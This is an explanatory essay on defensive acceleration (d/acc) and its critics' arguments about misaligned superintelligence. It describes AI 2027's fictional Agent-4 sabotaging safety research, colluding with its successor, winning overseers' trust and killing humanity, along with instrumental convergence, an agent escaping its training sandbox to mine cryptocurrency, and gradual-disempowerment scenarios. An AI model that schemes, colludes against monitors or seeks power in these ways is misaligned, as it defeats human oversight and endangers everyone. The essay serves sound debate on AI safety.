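# Decentralized defense against misaligned superintelligence

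## Defensive acceleration, misuse and misalignment

Defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is a strategy for making the world safer by speeding up technologies that favor defense over attack and spread power instead of concentrating it. Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed it in November 2023 as a position on technology in general, with artificial intelligence as one concern among several. The sharpest dispute about it is whether such defenses would help against an AI that is far more capable than anyone defending against it and does not share human aims.

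In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) took a position between two camps. Supporters of "effective accelerationism" wanted technology to advance as fast as possible, while many people who worried about AI wanted one company, government or international body to control the most powerful systems. Buterin agreed with the first camp that delay does great harm, and with the second that AI differs from earlier inventions because it is a new type of mind that could overtake human abilities. But he objected to centralizing control, because he thought too many plans for saving the world give a small group extreme and opaque power in the hope that the group will use it wisely.

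The "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential. The last comes from "differential technology development", which means favoring protective technologies over dangerous ones. That idea came from the effective altruism movement, whose members try to direct money and effort to where they do the most good. Buterin adds a link between defense and political freedom. He argues that when attack is easy, people need a strong protector, who tends to end up ruling them, but that small and open communities can survive without one if defense is easy. His standard example is Switzerland, which he thinks owes much of its decentralized government to its mountains.

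In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) considers what goes wrong when decentralization, defense or acceleration is missing. He argues that decentralization without defense leaves everyone exposed to catastrophe, or to a protector who takes control and keeps it. Defense under central control makes the center a danger, and his example is government-funded research on making viruses more dangerous, which may have caused the Covid pandemic. Defense without acceleration gives up the benefits of growth and gives an advantage to anyone who cheats.

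### The four areas of defense

Buterin divides defense into four areas, two in the physical world and two in the digital one.

Physical defense includes missile interceptors, but he thinks people underrate resilient infrastructure. He notes that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains. Tools that let communities live without long supply chains would therefore save many lives, and they would have little use in an attack.

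Biological defense aims to stop natural and engineered pandemics before they spread. It includes air filters, ultraviolet lamps that disinfect indoor air, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, and vaccines that local laboratories can make from openly shared designs. Buterin wants a system that can make a vaccine or other protection available worldwide within a month of the start of an outbreak.

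Cyber defense deals with attacks in which reasonable people readily agree on who the attacker is, such as theft from a digital wallet. Its tools include browsers that isolate each application from the rest of the computer, security chips in phones, and zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method for proving one fact, such as citizenship, without revealing anything else.

Information defense covers cases such as misinformation, where people dispute who is attacking whom. Buterin's favorite example is Community Notes, Twitter's fact-checking system, which displays notes that users across the political spectrum approve. He also recommends prediction markets, in which people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts.

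This kind of work is often called hardening. It makes computers, public health, information channels and physical infrastructure harder to attack, whoever the attacker is. Buterin concedes that some technologies are hard to classify as favoring attack or defense. Nuclear weapons favor attack, for example, but nuclear power favors neither side.

### Two ways AI could do harm

Misuse occurs when people deliberately use an AI to cause harm. According to the 2023 essay, a customer can already design a genetic sequence, send it to a laboratory for synthesis and receive the result within five days. The essay also notes that an engineered virus, unlike a nuclear missile, can be released anonymously. A terrorist who had an AI design such a virus would be misusing the AI, which would be doing what its user wanted.

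A misaligned AI, by contrast, pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Suppose a company trains an AI to do research, and the training leads it to sabotage experiments that would expose its real aims. The harm starts with the AI rather than with anyone's instructions, so it could occur even if everyone at the company meant well.

An air filter removes a virus from a room whether a terrorist or an AI released it, so proponents of defensive acceleration (d/acc) can claim that it covers both misuse and misalignment. But while a terrorist with an AI faces defenders who have AIs as good or better, a misaligned AI might be the most capable system in the world, and it might also have supplied the defenders' filters.

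How much that matters depends on how capable the AI is. Superintelligence means an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including strategy, science and persuasion. The takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People call it fast if it takes months or less and slow if it takes years or decades. The lead is the gap, in months or in capability, between the strongest AI and its nearest rivals. A multipolar world is one in which several independent actors or AIs have comparable power. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) illustrates this with a fictional leading company whose two strongest competitors are only a month behind, a scenario suggested by the competition among several companies for the lead at the start of 2026. Everyone in the debate worries about an AI takeover,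 in which AI systems gain control of the world's decisive resources and institutions against human wishes, by force or otherwise.

The usual explanation for why an AI would want any such thing is instrumental convergence, which means that very different goals call for the same intermediate steps. An AI that wants to prove theorems will prove more of them with more computers, and none at all if someone switches it off. The same holds for an AI that wants to run a factory or win at chess. Buterin wrote in 2023 that, for a very wide class of goals, a superintelligent AI would therefore find it useful to consume resources and secure its own safety. The Earth is full of resources, and humans are a predictable threat to the AI's safety, so it could have reason to act against them without hating them. Developers could try to give the AI the goal of protecting people, but he thought nobody knew how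 to do so in a way that would survive the first unexpected situation. He called the whole argument speculative, but added that it had withstood more than a decade of scrutiny. The argument covers only motive. Whether an AI could act on that motive depends on its abilities and on the obstacles it faces, and d/acc tries to strengthen the obstacles.

Buterin takes the danger seriously. In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, he put the probability of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at about 8 or 9 percent. He had lowered his estimate from 10 percent, mainly because AI seemed to have advanced less in the year to March 2024 than in the year before.

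Buterin also acknowledged in 2023, after describing the four areas, that they did not yet address superintelligent AI. In January 2025 he said that the most compelling argument against his earlier essay had come from the AI safety community. They argued that humanity could build all these defenses if it had half a century to prepare, but human-level AI might be three years away, and superintelligence another three years after that. Accelerating beneficial technology would therefore not be enough without also slowing down harmful technology. Buterin admitted that his first essay had offered no specific way to do this. He now suggested legal liability for AI harms and, if that proved too weak, a standby mechanism for cutting the world's computing capacity.

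### The race ending of AI 2027

Much of the argument concerns *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of the coming years that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. A single decision splits the scenario into two endings, a "slowdown" in which humans keep control and a "race" in which they all die.

The fictional American company OpenBrain leads the field and uses its AIs to build better AIs. A system that can do the work of the best human coder arrives in March 2027, and superintelligence follows in December. OpenBrain mostly rewards its AIs for succeeding at difficult tasks. It also tries to reward honesty, but it can't tell honest claims from claims that merely look honest, except in a narrow range of checkable statements. This training produces Agent-4, a system whose goals are to keep doing AI research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. It gives almost no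 weight to human preferences.

OpenBrain finds signs that Agent-4 may be sabotaging safety research. When an older AI adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, they perform better on some of this research, as if the noise had disrupted the sabotage. The evidence is circumstantial, however, and DeepCent, a Chinese rival, is two months behind. An oversight committee of company and government representatives votes six to four to keep using Agent-4.

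Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests instead of the company's. OpenBrain has Agent-4 monitor the new system, but the two work together against their overseers. This is collusion, in which AIs that were meant to check one another cooperate against human interests. Agent-5 wins trust mainly by being useful. Officials consult it for hours a day, the public gets access in 2028, and the armed forces take humans out of the loop after Agent-5 convinces them that China is using DeepCent's AIs to build terrifying new weapons. In 2029 the United States and China agree to replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. Both governments believe it will care about everyone's flourishing, but it embodies a bargain between the misaligned American and Chinese AIs.

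By 2030, Consensus-1's robot factories have spread so far that humans are in the way. It releases a dozen quiet-spreading biological weapons in major cities, waits until they have infected almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

The killing takes up very little of the race ending in AI 2027. For more than two years beforehand, people hand over one task and decision after another to AI, and AI 2027 estimates that December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of keeping control. This resembles gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose control through many voluntary handovers of work and decisions to AI, with no single attack. The race ending differs because a scheming AI encourages the handovers and later attacks.

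Nobody treats the details as a prediction. The authors compare guessing the strategy of such an AI to guessing the moves of a much better chess player, and Kokotajlo has since said that they do not expect events to go quite so fast. But the scenario is concrete enough to argue with, and Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, disputed how easily Consensus-1 could win, setting aside whether superintelligence would come so soon or be dangerous by default. He mainly objected that the leading AI acquires godlike powers while everyone else's defenses stay about the same. A day later Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, reposted the essay on the forum LessWrong with his objections, and a long discussion followed.

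### The pace of AI progress

When Buterin wrote his reply, the length of task that AIs could complete on their own was doubling about every seven months. He noted that if this trend continued without limit, AIs could work on their own for the equivalent of a whole human career in the mid-2030s, which is still very fast but much slower than in the scenario. Current systems are not superintelligent, though some have already broken into real organizations' computers during tests.

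### The critiques and the replies

Critics of d/acc make two separate arguments. The first is that defenses would fail because a superintelligence would find a better way to attack than any its opponents had anticipated. The second is that an AI that people trusted would not need to attack, because it could absorb its rivals, take over the institutions that run the defenses, and ensure that the important defenses never worked.

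Defenders of d/acc, and others who distrust a single controlling power, have four replies. Stronger defenses against the likely routes of attack could make a takeover too uncertain for an AI to risk. Developers could build tool AI, which acts only under a person's continuing direction, instead of agents that pursue goals on their own over long periods. Many AIs of comparable strength, controlled by different people or groups, could check one another. Governments could also keep in reserve the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one to two years, which Buterin calls a soft pause.

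## The case that no defense holds against a much smarter attacker

Passwords, border controls and disease surveillance work tolerably well against people. Critics of d/acc do not deny this, but they argue that such defenses depend on facts about human attackers that would not be true of a superintelligence. Strengthening the defenses would not help much if they still depended on those facts.

### What defenders can usually count on

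Most attackers have limited skill, numbers and patience. Few of the thieves a bank has to keep out are brilliant, and many will try an easier target after a few failures. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the alignment of superintelligent AI for two decades, expects a much more capable attacker. The least capable superintelligence described in MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) resembles a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. Each of them would do about two hundred years of work every week. Such an attacker could examine every line of the bank's software for mistakes, and then start on its suppliers' software.

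Fear of punishment also deters people. Someone who could poison a reservoir risks prison, but the police can't arrest a program, and an AI that has copied itself onto many computers can lose some copies and carry on. Still, an AI with goals would have something to lose, because people who discovered a failed attack would try to shut it down. Deterrence would stop working only if the AI expected to win or to escape notice.

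Many defenses work by recognizing methods that someone has used before. The PCR tests used for Covid, for instance, detect only viruses whose genetic sequences the laboratory already knows. Buterin therefore wants sensors that can also detect unfamiliar sequences. But a superintelligence could do original research in every field at once, and it might invent a weapon that isn't a virus and that nobody has built a sensor for.

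Defenders can also usually tell who is on their side. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) points out that people fighting spam don't have to wonder whether the spam filter is plotting against them. The paper, from the AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*), borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided attackers into the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and everyone else. A good password will stop everyone else, but the Mossad will replace your phone with a phone-shaped piece of uranium. Intelligence agencies that face such capable opponents do use good passwords, but they also work hard to make sure their own employees aren't enemy spies. For AI, the equivalent of this vetting is alignment. A misaligned AI that writes a hospital's software or manages a power grid is already inside the institution that is supposed to keep attackers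 out.

### The argument from unknown routes

In his reply to AI 2027, Buterin took the AI's likely weapons one at a time (disease, hacking and persuasion) and argued that each might fail. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, thought this missed the point. In the discussion under Kokotajlo's repost, he wrote that whatever method a superintelligence chose for killing people would probably be better than any specific plan people could think of. MIRI holds that humans could anticipate a hundred new kinds of attack and still have covered only a small fraction of what is possible. Two of its leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argue against building superintelligence in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

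The argument runs as follows:

1. Defenders can block the routes of attack they have thought of, plus any others that the same defenses happen to cover.
2. A much better strategist can think of routes that the defenders have not.
3. At least one of those routes is still open and would work.
4. The attacker needs only one route to work.
5. So blocking every route that humans can name would not stop a misaligned superintelligence from taking over.

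Some historical evidence supports the idea that better strategists find new routes of attack. MIRI compares fighting a superintelligence to an 11th-century army fighting a 21st-century one. A medieval king could have fortified his castle against every siege engine he knew of, and it still would not have protected him from aircraft.

The premise that an open route remains is much less certain. A brilliant strategist can find a good option that others have missed, but only if one exists. Some defenses also work against attacks that nobody foresaw. An air filter traps particles whether or not anyone predicted the germ they carry, and a hacker can't reach a computer over a network it isn't connected to. Kokotajlo himself accepts that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could foil any particular strategy, including bioweapons, if it prepared carefully. He fears that the stronger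 AI would think of a strategy the rival had not, or would sabotage the rival's countermeasures.

The claim that no defense would hold depends on how many workable ways to attack exist. MIRI thinks there are a great many, because real life offers far more options than a game does. This is plausible, but nobody has a way to count them.

### Only one try

Societies have usually learned to manage dangerous technologies only after being harmed by them. Companies started adding lead to gasoline in the 1920s. Workers at the plants went mad and died, and exhaust fumes put lead into the blood of hundreds of millions of people, but American regulators did not begin to phase out leaded gasoline until the 1970s. The blogger alont, in *It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously* (2026), tells this story as a warning to optimists who remember only the technologies that worked out. Buterin was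 more hopeful in his 2023 essay, arguing from smog, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer that the next version of a civilization's technology fixes the problems the last one caused.

That method works only if people survive each failure and can correct it. Leaded gasoline did enormous harm, but it left plenty of people who were able to ban it. If a superintelligence took over, there might be nobody able to make the next version. MIRI therefore argues that people have to solve many of the problems of alignment on the "first critical try", without having practiced on a system that posed the same danger. Developers can test how an AI behaves when it has no real chance to seize power, but MIRI compares this to judging whether someone would abuse high office by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching.

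The difficulty applies to defenses as well as to alignment. A company can pay experts to break into its network and then repair whatever they exploited. It can't do the same with an attacker that doesn't exist yet, and once one exists, any test would be a real attack. People might not know when that point had come. As alont puts it, every time developers train a more capable system, they are betting that this is not the one that crosses the threshold.

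Some people think this argument exaggerates how sharply stronger AIs will differ from weaker ones. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that an organization will not trust an AI with important decisions until it has performed reliably in less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them from a shop, its makers would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. That seems right about clumsy systems, but critics of decentralized defense are worried about an AI that would behave well in minor tasks until it was trusted with important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deception is an engineering problem, that developers already test for it, and that better AI also makes it easier to detect. Whether they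 are right depends on how much developers can learn about stronger AIs from the failures of weaker ones.

Yudkowsky doubts that people would learn enough even from a disaster they survived. He noted in the LessWrong discussion that the Covid pandemic had not ended laboratory research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone led to huge investment in defenses against the next outbreak. He also asked why, if defensive AI could be expected to stay ahead, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the first cases occurred.

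### Sheep, wolves and police

Buterin wants defenses that "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves", by which he means having a single dominant power watch everyone on Earth for signs of a threat. He thinks this can't work in a world of rival powers, and that a strong AI could take over any central defense system and turn it against the people it was meant to protect. He would therefore put more of the effort into hardening potential targets.

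Kokotajlo wrote that this might be the only one of Buterin's policy conclusions he disagreed with. He too would choose armor over hunting down threats, but sometimes that choice isn't available. Societies prevent murder by sending police after murderers, because giving everyone body armor isn't feasible. He thinks superintelligence is similar, and that the best strategy is to make sure the most powerful AIs at any given time are aligned. The world could perhaps tolerate some weaker misaligned AIs.

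The comparison works because the police are stronger than any murderer. If the strongest AI in the world is misaligned, nothing stronger can stop it, so Kokotajlo's answer only helps if people solve alignment in time. Buterin argues that building one dominant AI and trusting it to be aligned would leave people without countermeasures if it turned out not to be. Kokotajlo agrees that one dominant AI should not be the only plan. He would like governments to regulate the development of advanced AI jointly, and he thinks this could work even if attack is generally easier than defense. The two disagree mainly about how much defenses would help once the strongest AI was already misaligned, and Kokotajlo thinks they would help little.

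### Does intelligence turn into power?

These arguments assume that an AI that thinks much better than people could also do much more than people. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that this follows. They distinguish capability, which is what a system is able to do, from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today are biologically little different from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools.

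On this view, growing capability leads to a loss of control only if it first leads to growing power, and people can intervene at either step. Those who fear superintelligence mostly assume that nobody could keep power from a sufficiently capable AI, so they concentrate on what the AI would do with it. Narayanan and Kapoor focus instead on keeping AI from gaining that power. They recommend giving each system access only to what its task requires, installing circuit breakers that halt it when it crosses a preset limit, and hardening critical infrastructure against both misuse and misalignment. On a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Kapoor has also argued that even capable systems can't wield real power without human and institutional choices. Critics can accept this and still worry that people might make those choices for an AI they trusted.

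Narayanan and Kapoor go further and suggest that in many fields humans are already close to the limit of what is achievable. Machines easily beat people at chess because chess rewards fast calculation, but elections depend partly on chance, which no amount of thinking can remove. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting world events or at persuading others to act against their own interests.

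The AI Futures Project agrees that such limits exist but sees no reason why they should lie at the human level. Forecasting has improved several times since the 1980s, first when researchers identified unusually good forecasters, and later when they found better ways to combine many people's predictions. Anyone who called the best method unbeatable in 1980 or in 2010 would have been wrong. This is a good answer to the claim that humans are near the limit, but it doesn't establish that a higher limit would be decisive, since an AI could be noticeably better at predicting elections without being able to conquer anyone.

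Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, has a more practical objection, which alont quotes to rebut. Ball thinks taking over the world would involve too many steps that need capital, depend on complex systems that even a superintelligence could not predict, require knowledge that people keep secret, or run into human oversight. He draws on the scientist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, which says that the only way to find out what some systems will do is to run them and watch. Ball also doubts that a baby with an enormous IQ, raised by Aristotle, would have reinvented modern science.

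The blogger replies that an AI, unlike the baby, would start with much of humanity's recorded knowledge, and that it would only have to cope with complexity better than people do, not predict anything perfectly. *What if superintelligence is just weak*, another response to Ball, similarly argues that an AI would not need to be omnipotent. As for the other obstacles, alont mentions ROME, an AI agent that broke out of its restricted environment while researchers affiliated with Alibaba were training it and began mining cryptocurrency without being told to. Secrets also leak. At least eight Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and in 2025 nine engineers at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC took more than a thousand photographs of confidential process diagrams.

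These examples show that people, or even today's AIs, can sometimes get past each obstacle. But Ball stressed that his confidence came from the combination of obstacles, and answering them one by one doesn't address the combination. A plan with ten steps, each with a 90 percent chance of success, would succeed only about 35 percent of the time. An AI that could pursue five such plans, each independent of the rest, would have about an 88 percent chance that at least one worked. MIRI expects a superintelligence to prepare many plans at once if it needs to. The plans would probably not be independent, though, because one visible failure would put people on their guard against the others.

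MIRI concedes that the physical world would slow an AI down. New technologies usually need testing, and a civilization that thought ten thousand times faster than ours would not develop them ten thousand times faster, just as a car that was a hundred times faster would not make a trip to the supermarket a hundred times shorter, because of traffic and the time spent in the shop. But MIRI expects a superintelligence to need fewer tests, as designers of space probes do when they plan carefully and run cheap simulations because they can't afford many real trials. It might also prefer to work with tiny machines or engineered microbes, which can carry out experiments much faster than anything on a human scale. It is unclear how much time these methods would save. A simulation is limited by the knowledge that goes into it, and if Ball is right about irreducible systems, some of that knowledge will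 come only from waiting to see what happens.

### Chess with missing pieces

The critics often use chess as a comparison. MIRI quotes Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, describing the world as a larger chessboard on which machines may one day make better moves than people. In an ordinary game, however, both sides start with the same pieces, whereas humans would begin a conflict with AI controlling the armies, the power stations and the buildings that house the AI's computers. A better comparison is chess at odds, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. Results from such games give a rough measure of how much skill a head start can offset.

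An extra knight was once enough for a grandmaster to beat a chess program. In *Knight Slays Dragon* (2020), the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon describes how he beat Komodo 5–1 with that advantage. Joel Benjamin, an American grandmaster, later won a slow match at knight odds against Leela Chess Zero, though *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* describes it as close. Several people outside the regular Leela project adapted its standard program to play at odds.

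Leela has since improved a great deal. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, played it at blitz, with three minutes a side plus two seconds per move, and Leela started each game without one of its knights. He won one game, drew two and lost thirteen. Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela* says this was a good result, since other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4 percent in 80 games. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that he then played with an extra rook, which is worth more than a knight, and was surprised to lose by 9.5 to 4.5.

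In March 2026 the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs these versions of Leela on his home computers, described a still larger handicap in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). The program gave up its queen, and its opponent gave up a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games. Grandmasters and international masters, the next rank down, played more than 400 games at the slowest speed he allowed. Only the elite grandmaster Jeffery Xiong succeeded, scoring 20 to 14.

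Time to think makes a large difference for human players. At rook odds in blitz, players from the world's top 50 won 9 games against Leela, drew 11 and lost 39. In November 2025 a much weaker group played at the same odds in Jerusalem, with 90 minutes each and 30 extra seconds a move, while Leela still moved at blitz speed. They won 5 games, drew 8 and lost 18. After adjusting for the players' strength, Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that the extra time was worth about 600 rating points, and that a typical international master would break even in a slow game with an extra rook. The players still had little room for error, and nobody in Jerusalem won a rook-odds game with an accuracy below 97 percent, as measured by another chess program.

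So a head start can beat superior skill, which counts against the claim that a smarter player always wins. But the head start has to be far bigger than most chess players would have guessed, and it may have to keep growing as the program improves. *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* explains that extra minutes help the weaker side much more than the side giving odds. But in a conflict with a superintelligence, the humans would be short of time, except where slow physical work slowed both sides.

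The chess analogy is imperfect, and the differences don't all favor the same side. Chess has no luck or hidden information, so skill probably counts for more in chess than it would in a world full of accidents and unknown facts. Xiong's rivals found draws fairly easy to get, because Leela often repeated moves when it was far behind, but draws did not help them win the prize. Humanity might be content with a draw, since that would mean survival, but it would have to hold its position for as long as the AI existed.

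Other differences favor the AI. Chess players know all the legal moves, who their opponent is, and that a game has begun. They can also lose and try again. Xiong had a losing record on his first day and said that many earlier games against Leela at queen odds had helped him. Defenders would get no such practice in the case the critics describe.

The most important difference from chess may be how the stronger player gets its resources. Leela has to make up for its missing rook through play, but an AI trusted by a company and a government might be given control of factories, laboratories and weapons. Kokotajlo thinks that by then the AI would have both more skill and more resources than its opponents.

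## The case that misaligned AI would not need to attack

Critics of d/acc argue that AI could come to control companies, governments and armies because people put it in charge of them. Hardening does little against a system that already works inside the institution, just as a bank's locks do not keep out its manager.

People could lose control to AI without being attacked. A misaligned AI could win the trust of powerful people and use that trust to get rid of rivals. Institutions that no longer needed people could stop serving them, even if no AI was scheming. People could also come to rely on AI so heavily that switching it off would do too much harm.

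### Trust, mergers and lobbying

In AI 2027, the leaders of OpenBrain wrongly conclude in late 2027 that their AIs are aligned. Kokotajlo thinks that what they see afterward would seem to confirm their conclusion. A misaligned AI that wants more power has good reason to do excellent work until it has enough.

Once OpenBrain and the American government trust the AIs, the company can remove its competitors by ordinary business methods. Its products are better, so its rivals lose customers, and it buys or forms partnerships with some of them. The American AI projects merge in the scenario's slowdown ending, and Kokotajlo imagines a similar merger in 2028 in the race ending. The world still gets amazing new technologies, but nearly all come from AIs that OpenBrain or its Chinese rival DeepCent built, or from those AIs' descendants. If the two groups of AIs then strike a deal, they can exclude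 everyone else.

Academics or a small company might still discover in 2028 how to build an aligned AI of roughly human ability. Kokotajlo expects this to come too late, and he thinks OpenBrain's AIs could hold such projects back with regulation and distractions. For example, the AIs might recommend safety tests so expensive that only the largest company could afford them. Officials could adopt the rule in good faith, without any hacking.

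Kokotajlo accepts that hardening might prevent a quick and total AI victory, but he doesn't think it would stop the AIs from winning in the end. If France had secured its power grid and networks against even superintelligent hackers, it would keep its power but still face an army of robots and drones from factories in the United States and China.

Buterin's defenses therefore require that local authorities control physical security and that no single AI controls all of those authorities. He thinks governments can choose to stay independent by combining locally developed and open-source technology instead of all relying on the same contractor. Kokotajlo agrees that the United States could arm itself in a way that would be safe even if all of OpenBrain's AIs were misaligned. He doubts it would, because the precautions would slow it down in the race with China, its leaders would already believe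 the AIs were trustworthy, and the AIs would be better at politics than anyone who disagreed.

Companies already buy their rivals and lobby for helpful rules, so that part of the story is plausible. Hiding their aims for years would be harder for the AIs. Eli Lifland, another author of AI 2027, pointed out in the LessWrong discussion that they would have to keep people from discovering a good way to evaluate alignment. He thought a superintelligence could probably do this, but that having to do it might seriously constrain AIs only somewhat more capable than humans. If so, people's best chance of catching a misaligned AI would come early, before they had given it much power.

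Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write his own scenario, running to about 2035, in which the misaligned AIs fail to take over even though leaders trust them, or never win that trust. He predicted that Buterin would have trouble saying who would build the tools to help people resist manipulation, because nobody would know how to build them before 2028, and by then OpenBrain's AIs might be undermining anyone who tried. Writing such a scenario would be a good way to find gaps in Buterin's strategy, though a scenario without gaps could still be unlikely.

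### When institutions no longer need people

People could also lose control without any AI planning it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well, if imperfectly. People partly ensure this through deliberate choices, such as voting and boycotts, but Kulveit and colleagues think it matters more that these systems can't run without people. Kulveit sums up the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* by saying that once human thinking stops being useful to such systems, we should expect them to serve humans less well.

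People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas supply it, and because customers earn money by doing useful work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and workers have received about 60 percent of GDP for over a century. If AI did the work more cheaply, most people would lose their main source of income and therefore much of their influence over what the economy produces. Companies that checked every AI decision would be slower than companies that didn't, so even reluctant managers would feel pressure to stop checking.

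Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than they are today, but they direct an ever smaller part of the economy. In the absolute case, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses can outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that kills its followers eventually runs out of them, which limits how harmful a successful ideology can be. That limit would weaken if AIs could create and spread ideas among themselves. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile personality and called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later AIs. With a few lines of instructions, people could then get Llama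 3.1, another company's model, to behave like Sydney.

Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. This gives even a dictator some reason to keep people educated and reasonably content, and the police or army can refuse to shoot at a crowd. States that get their revenue from oil instead of taxes already tend to listen less to their citizens. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and AI systems did most of the policing, every government might be in a similar position. Elections could continue, but politicians might ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them, and even what the existing law was.

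The economy, culture and the state may not keep one another in check. If people lost their wages, the state could tax AI companies and give everyone an income, but people would then rely on a state that no longer needed them. Regulating AI-made culture would give officials more control over what citizens saw and believed. Giving voters more power over the state would help only if AI-made culture had not already distorted what they wanted. Companies that profited from AI would also have money to spend on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

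### Earlier versions of the argument

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described how trial and error could lead society astray. Trial and error is a powerful way to pursue anything that people can measure quickly, and AI will make it more powerful. A police department can measure how many crimes people report more easily than how many occur. An AI that minimized reports might prevent some crimes at first, but it would eventually find it easier to discourage people from reporting them. People could notice and choose a better measurement, but Christiano expects society to become too complicated for them to keep doing this without help from AI, which would itself be optimizing some measurement.

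Some AIs might also seek influence for its own sake. Christiano argues that training could favor them, since doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. At first they would make themselves useful and look harmless, much like the AIs in Kokotajlo's account. But Christiano describes many such systems, spread across the economy.

Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, made competition the main cause of disaster in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In his central story, companies adopt software that advises managers and soon does their jobs. Companies without it fall behind. The most automated companies begin trading mainly with one another, because they can make deals faster than any human, and they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Consumers get cheap goods, so harm is hard to prove in court. The companies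 eventually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and breathable air.

Critch tells the story several times, changing whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first and whether banks keep up, but it always ends the same way. He compares this to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler soon catches up. Likewise, shutting down or aligning one company would not stop the rest.

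Critch's scenario is awkward for d/acc, which treats the concentration of power as a major danger. No company or government dominates in the scenario, yet humanity still dies out. Spreading power among more companies would not help if competition among them pushed people out.

### Systems people can't afford to switch off

Suppose a city has an AI buy everything it needs, from road salt to medicine for its clinics. At first, forty purchasing officers check its choices. The AI saves $20 million a year and its choices are nearly always sensible, so after three years only five officers remain. Switching the AI off would be a nuisance, but the city could rehire people who remember how to do the job.

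The city next has the AI protect its computer networks. Attacks come too quickly for people to respond, so the city lets the AI block accounts and change software without asking. The AI also decides which of the day's thousands of alerts a person needs to see. Then the city lets it forecast tax revenue, water use and hospital admissions, because it does so more accurately than the budget office. The AI now buys whatever its own forecasts call for, and suppliers have installed AIs to negotiate with it. The city council relies on the AI's records to judge how well all this is working.

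The mayor can still switch the AI off, but then orders for water-treatment chemicals would stop, the networks would lose their protection, and nobody would know how much the city could afford to spend next month. Keeping a team that could do the work by hand might cost $5 million a year, and a neighboring city without one could charge lower taxes. So the mayor waits for clear evidence of a problem, and most of that evidence would have to come from the AI's own records.

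The city could ask other AIs to check the first one. But Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* explains that similar AIs can all make the same mistake at once, which looks like agreement to a human supervisor.

The AI in this example might have no hidden aims and just favor suppliers who make its savings look large. If it did have hidden aims, the city's dependence would protect the AI just as well.

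Reversing course would be even harder for a whole society. Christiano said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that people would eventually be unable to undo the handover, both because they would have no alternative and because the AI systems could stop them. In one of Critch's stories, governments find that they can't shut down the production web without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on those companies to survive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly expects AI to have human supporters. Employees, service firms and infrastructure providers whose income depended on AI could form a powerful political bloc to defend it.

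Christiano thinks people might lose control suddenly even if their dependence on automated systems had grown slowly. During a war or natural disaster, a few of these systems might fail and set off failures in others, when people could no longer manage without them. Or a general might give an order and find that the automated army ignored it, and attempts to regain control might fail for the same reason.

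### Would all humans lose power?

Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the most convincing versions of this story either depend on misaligned AI or leave a small group of humans in control. People who lost their wages could still own shares and land, and have AIs invest for them. If AIs earned wages, competition among easily copied workers might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. Humans would still own nearly everything, though some would be vastly richer than others.

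Davidson also finds it hard to see how presidents and the heads of AI companies would lose control if they had solved alignment. There would be only a few dozen of them, they would badly want to keep their power, and they could ask truthful AIs to warn them of danger. He guesses that all humans losing power even though alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

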